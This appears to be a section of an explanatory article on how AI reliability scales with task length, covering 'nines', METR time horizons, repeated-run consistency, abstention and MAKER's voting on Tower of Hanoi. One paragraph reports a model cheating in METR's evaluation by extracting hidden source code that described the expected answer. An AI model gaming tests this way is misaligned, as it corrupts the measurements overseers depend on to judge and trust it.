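Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but lets a model complete tasks ten times as long at the same overall success rate. Small gains on short benchmarks can therefore hide large gains on long tasks, which is the illusion in Sinha and colleagues' title. The table also shows that requiring 99% success on the whole task, instead of 50%, makes the manageable task about 69 times shorter. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its 2,100 steps at 50% would shrink to about 30 at 99%.

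### Success falls with problem size

Newer work finds the same pattern on other simple tasks. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to add a list of numbers, check whether brackets were properly nested, tell whether a string contained an odd number of ones, or find the item at a given position in a list. The problems ranged from 2 to 500 items, with 100 problems at each size.

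The team described success on problems with n items by

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the success rate at the start of the curve, p∞ is the rate it approaches on very large problems, and ν measures how quickly success declines. On addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Doubling the number of parameters raised ν by about 61%, so manageable length grew more slowly than model size. The larger models did not consistently need fewer tokens for a correct answer.

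If the largest model's curve started at 100% and fell towards zero, its success rate would be 50% for lists of 252 numbers and 99% for lists of only 4. The curve is probably too pessimistic for such short lists, because it was fitted mostly to much longer ones. All five models reason, so the study can't show how much of their reliability came from reasoning training. They are also old and relatively small, and the 70-billion-parameter model has a different base from the other four.

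### Counting nines

Percentages hide most of the progress near 100%, so engineers often count "nines" instead:

nines = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A success rate of 90% has one nine, 99% has two, and 99.9% has three. Each additional nine removes 90% of the remaining errors. Improving from 40% to 45% adds only 0.04 nines, while improving from 95% to 99.5% adds one.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use this scale to ask what reliability costs in training compute. They start from the loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If an answer has T tokens, each of which must be right, accuracy is roughly e^(−LT), and when errors are rare the error rate is about LT. Loss falls as a small power of training compute C:

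error ≈ A · T · C^(−α)

where A and α are constants. The number of nines therefore rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. With the exponent from a well-known study of pre-training, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. At that rate, a whole nine would take about three million times as much.

No developer could add many nines of reliability this way. But the calculation assumes that tokens are independent and that one bad token ruins an answer, so it ignores the corrections reasoning models sometimes make. It also leaves out better training methods and outside checks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites a more hopeful rule from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the "march of nines". Under this rule, each additional nine takes roughly the same engineering effort as the one before. Besides enlarging the model, engineers can narrow the task or add a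 check.

The choice of scale also affects which model seems to be ahead. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any score with a maximum of 100% makes a cheap model and an expensive one look more alike as both improve. A model that is right 99% of the time scores less than a point below one that is right 99.9% of the time, yet it makes ten times as many errors. Someone who reviews all of a model's work every few hours may hardly notice the difference, but the more accurate model is worth far more to someone who wants to leave it alone for as long as possible. To keep a 95% chance that no error occurs between two checks, a person would have to check every 5 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and every 51 steps at 99.9%.

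### Time horizons at higher success rates

METR's time horizons show how much shorter realistic tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a skilled person needs for the task, then reads off the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

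GPT-5's time horizon at 50% success is about 5.5 times its horizon at 80%. If the risk of failure per minute of work were constant, it would be only 3.1 times as long. Success therefore declines more gradually with task length than a constant risk predicts, so requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon by more. If METR's curve for GPT-5 held all the way to 99%, the horizon at that success rate would be about half a minute.

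METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the others, because the 50% and 80% trends are similar. Even so, the 99% horizon could be years behind. Closing a 280-fold gap would take about eight doublings, or nearly five years at the seven-month doubling time METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

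Slower growth in computing power could lengthen the delay between 50% and 80% reliability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, project that it would push back a one-month time horizon by four years at 50% reliability and by seven years at 80%, relative to the earlier trend. The 80% milestone comes later, so more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period. Their projection assumes that AI does not speed up its own development by replacing human researchers, an assumption that has become harder to defend.

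A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell these groups apart in advance could rely on it fairly well for the first group. However, six runs per task are too few to show that it would succeed 99% of the time on those tasks.

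Estimates for newer models are much less precise. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% reliability and about 1 hour for 80%. METR then corrected a statistical mistake, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

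Cheating adds to the problem. The result of METR's (2026) June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited faults in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were also warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities had become harder to measure.

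Difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with human time either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, so a small change in ability can move it a long way. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though they hardly changed the doubling time.

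### Running the same task five times

The direct way to measure reliability is to repeat tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data the agents received.

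Their measure of consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do.

Consistency was low for all 15 models, including the newest. Agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Over 24 months of releases, a combined reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than non-reasoning models, though the difference was smaller than the difference in accuracy.

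Part of this result follows from the definition, which counts a model that always fails as perfectly consistent. If an older model succeeds at a task 10% of the time and a newer one succeeds 50% of the time, the newer model is better by any ordinary standard, but its expected consistency is lower. AISI counted only tasks that a model was able to do, and found that newer models succeeded more reliably on most benchmarks. The two studies also used different tasks, but they mostly agree that current agents often fail at tasks they can do.

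This may be acceptable for a user who reviews each result. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite their errors because programmers check the code before using it. An agent that issues refunds without review lacks that protection, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. Newer models broke the rules less often, and serious violations were rare.

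Other industries set much stricter targets. The strictest level of a common industrial safety standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000 (five nines), and US aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours (nine nines). Both targets cover only dangerous failures, so an AI system that often fails harmlessly could in principle meet them.

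### False statements and declining to answer

A model can fail harmlessly by declining to answer. Under Stroebl and colleagues' scoring, a wrong answer loses c times as much as a correct one gains, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). That threshold is 90% when c is 9 and 99% when c is 99.

The usual reward in RLVR sets c to zero, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Even a guess with a 5% chance of success therefore has a higher expected reward than declining. Developers can change this incentive by penalising wrong answers or rewarding the model for declining questions that have no answer. A model's behaviour also depends on the rest of its training.

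*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) cites tests by the company Vectara in which reasoning models added unsupported claims to document summaries considerably more often than other models did. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro all exceeded 10%, and one version of Grok reached 20.2%. The tests compared different models, not the same models with reasoning on and off, so something other than reasoning may explain the gap. The length of the summaries could also matter, since a summary with 20 claims has about a 10% chance of at least one error even if each claim is wrong only 0.5% of the time.

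The paper's experiment shows how small error rates build up. In its guessing game, answers to a series of questions narrow down a set of Wikipedia abstracts. The five best models answered wrongly in 0% to 3.5% of judged rounds, and Claude Opus 5 in 3.3% to 20.8%. With 16 abstracts, 62.5% of Opus 5's games contained a wrong answer, although it remained good at dividing up the abstracts. Four questions are enough to find one abstract among 16, and at a 20.8% error rate, four rounds would contain at least one error 61% of the time.

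A model can decline at the right moments only if it has some idea of when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, then measured the calibration and discrimination of those ratings. Calibration is how closely the ratings match actual success rates. If it is perfect, tasks rated 80% succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the ratings separate successes from failures. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for choosing which answers to check.

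Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

A medical example shows why discrimination matters more here. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about drug doses and gets 50 wrong, and a pharmacist has time to check the 500 answers with the lowest confidence. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, about 25 errors remain among the 500 unchecked answers, a rate of 5%. If 45 of the 50 errors are among the checked answers, only 5 remain, a rate of 1%. A rate of 0.1% would require at least 99% of the errors to be among the checked answers.

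More thinking is not an obvious substitute for the pharmacist, since resubmission often made medical answers worse in AISI's tests.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) presents the best case for getting reliability from search. Its system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. At 99% accuracy per move, the chance of doing this would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷.

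MAKER works as follows:

1. It splits the task into single moves and gives each one to a fresh model call, which sees only the information needed for that move. Earlier mistakes and irrelevant text can't build up in the prompt.
2. It samples answers for the move until one answer has k more votes than any other.
3. It discards responses that show signs of trouble, such as an answer in the wrong format, because such a response is more likely to contain other errors as well.
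4. It applies the winning move and goes on to the next.

If the right move has probability p and competes against a single wrong one, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This table applies the formula to all 1,048,575 moves, with p at 99%:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a move is wrong | Chance of no error in the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
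| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Reaching a lead of four takes slightly more than four votes per move on average, so about four times the computation raises the system's chance of success from practically zero to 99%. Each vote added to the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. Even at 90% accuracy per move, a lead of nine would be enough.

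Voting on complete solutions would not achieve this, because hardly any would be right. Splitting the task keeps the right answer the most common one at each vote. In this case the reliability came from the outside program, and the team found that relatively small models without reasoning training were good enough.

### What voting cannot remove

MAKER works only if, at every step, the model is more likely to choose the right move than any particular wrong one. Suppose that at one step in 100,000, the model prefers the same wrong move every time. A task with a million steps would contain about ten such steps and almost certainly fail. Requiring a larger voting lead would only make the wrong move more certain to win. Low average error is therefore not enough for a long task, because success depends on how often the model's samples make the same error.

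Shared errors seem common on harder judgements. Iyengar's model judges, for example, often accepted the same wrong answers. Voting also helped less in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, where combining parallel outputs did not reproduce the gains from a larger model. MAKER discards suspicious responses, which reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them, because a model can give a confident wrong answer in the correct format.

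The method also assumes that someone has already divided the task into steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, every step has the same form and one right answer, and software can run the vote by counting identical answers. A doctor deciding which disease to test for first has no list of steps to follow, and voting on each step would not reveal that the steps were poorly chosen. Meyerson and colleagues say that finding good divisions automatically is an open problem.

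Exact checks can remove even shared errors if they cover what the user cares about. A check that a dose is within the permitted range will stop a tenfold overdose but accept the right dose of the wrong drug. Errors that the checks miss may also be hard to find in an evaluation.

Many routine tasks probably divide into small steps with checkable results, and search could give those tasks several more nines of reliability with modest extra compute. None of these results shows that search can do the same for open-ended judgements.

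### How many error-free trials are enough?

To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds more than a share p of the time, a tester needs n error-free trials, where pⁿ is at most 5%:

| Claimed success rate | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |
| 99.999% | 299,572 |

The number of error-free trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the permitted error rate, or 2,995 for a claim of 99.9% reliability. If one error occurs, the tester needs about 4,740 trials to support the same claim. A system must be more reliable than the claim to have a good chance of passing. One that is right exactly 99.9% of the time completes 2,995 trials without an error only 5% of the time, while one that is right 99.99% of the time does so 74% of the time.

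Current evaluations are too small to support claims of high reliability. Rabanser and colleagues' 130 runs per model on τ-bench could not have ruled out an error rate of 2.3%, even if every run had succeeded. The runs were also repeats of only 26 tasks, and repeats provide little evidence about performance on new tasks. Supporting such claims requires testing different cases, drawn at random from the work the system will do.

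The answer key must have a lower error rate than the system it is used to test. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. At a target of 99.9%, even three wrong answers in a key of 2,995 would make a perfect system appear to fail.

A good test would compare four settings of one model at equal compute: reasoning off and reasoning on, each with and without voting and outside checks. It would use new questions with answers confirmed by several experts, including some reworded questions and some that are impossible to answer. It would weight wrong answers by the harm they would do and let the model decline to answer, though a model that declined every question would be useless despite making no errors. Distinguishing an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% would take about 23,000 questions per setting,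 or fewer if all settings used the same questions and mostly failed on the same ones.

Reasoning's gains carry over to work that demands high reliability if it removes as large a share of the errors on the easiest questions as on hard ones. If the same few errors survive in all four settings, more test-time search of these kinds won't remove them. Beyond 99.999% reliability, testing alone becomes impractical. Confirming a rate of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without such an error, so safety engineers also analyse how each part of a system can fail. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model in comparable detail.
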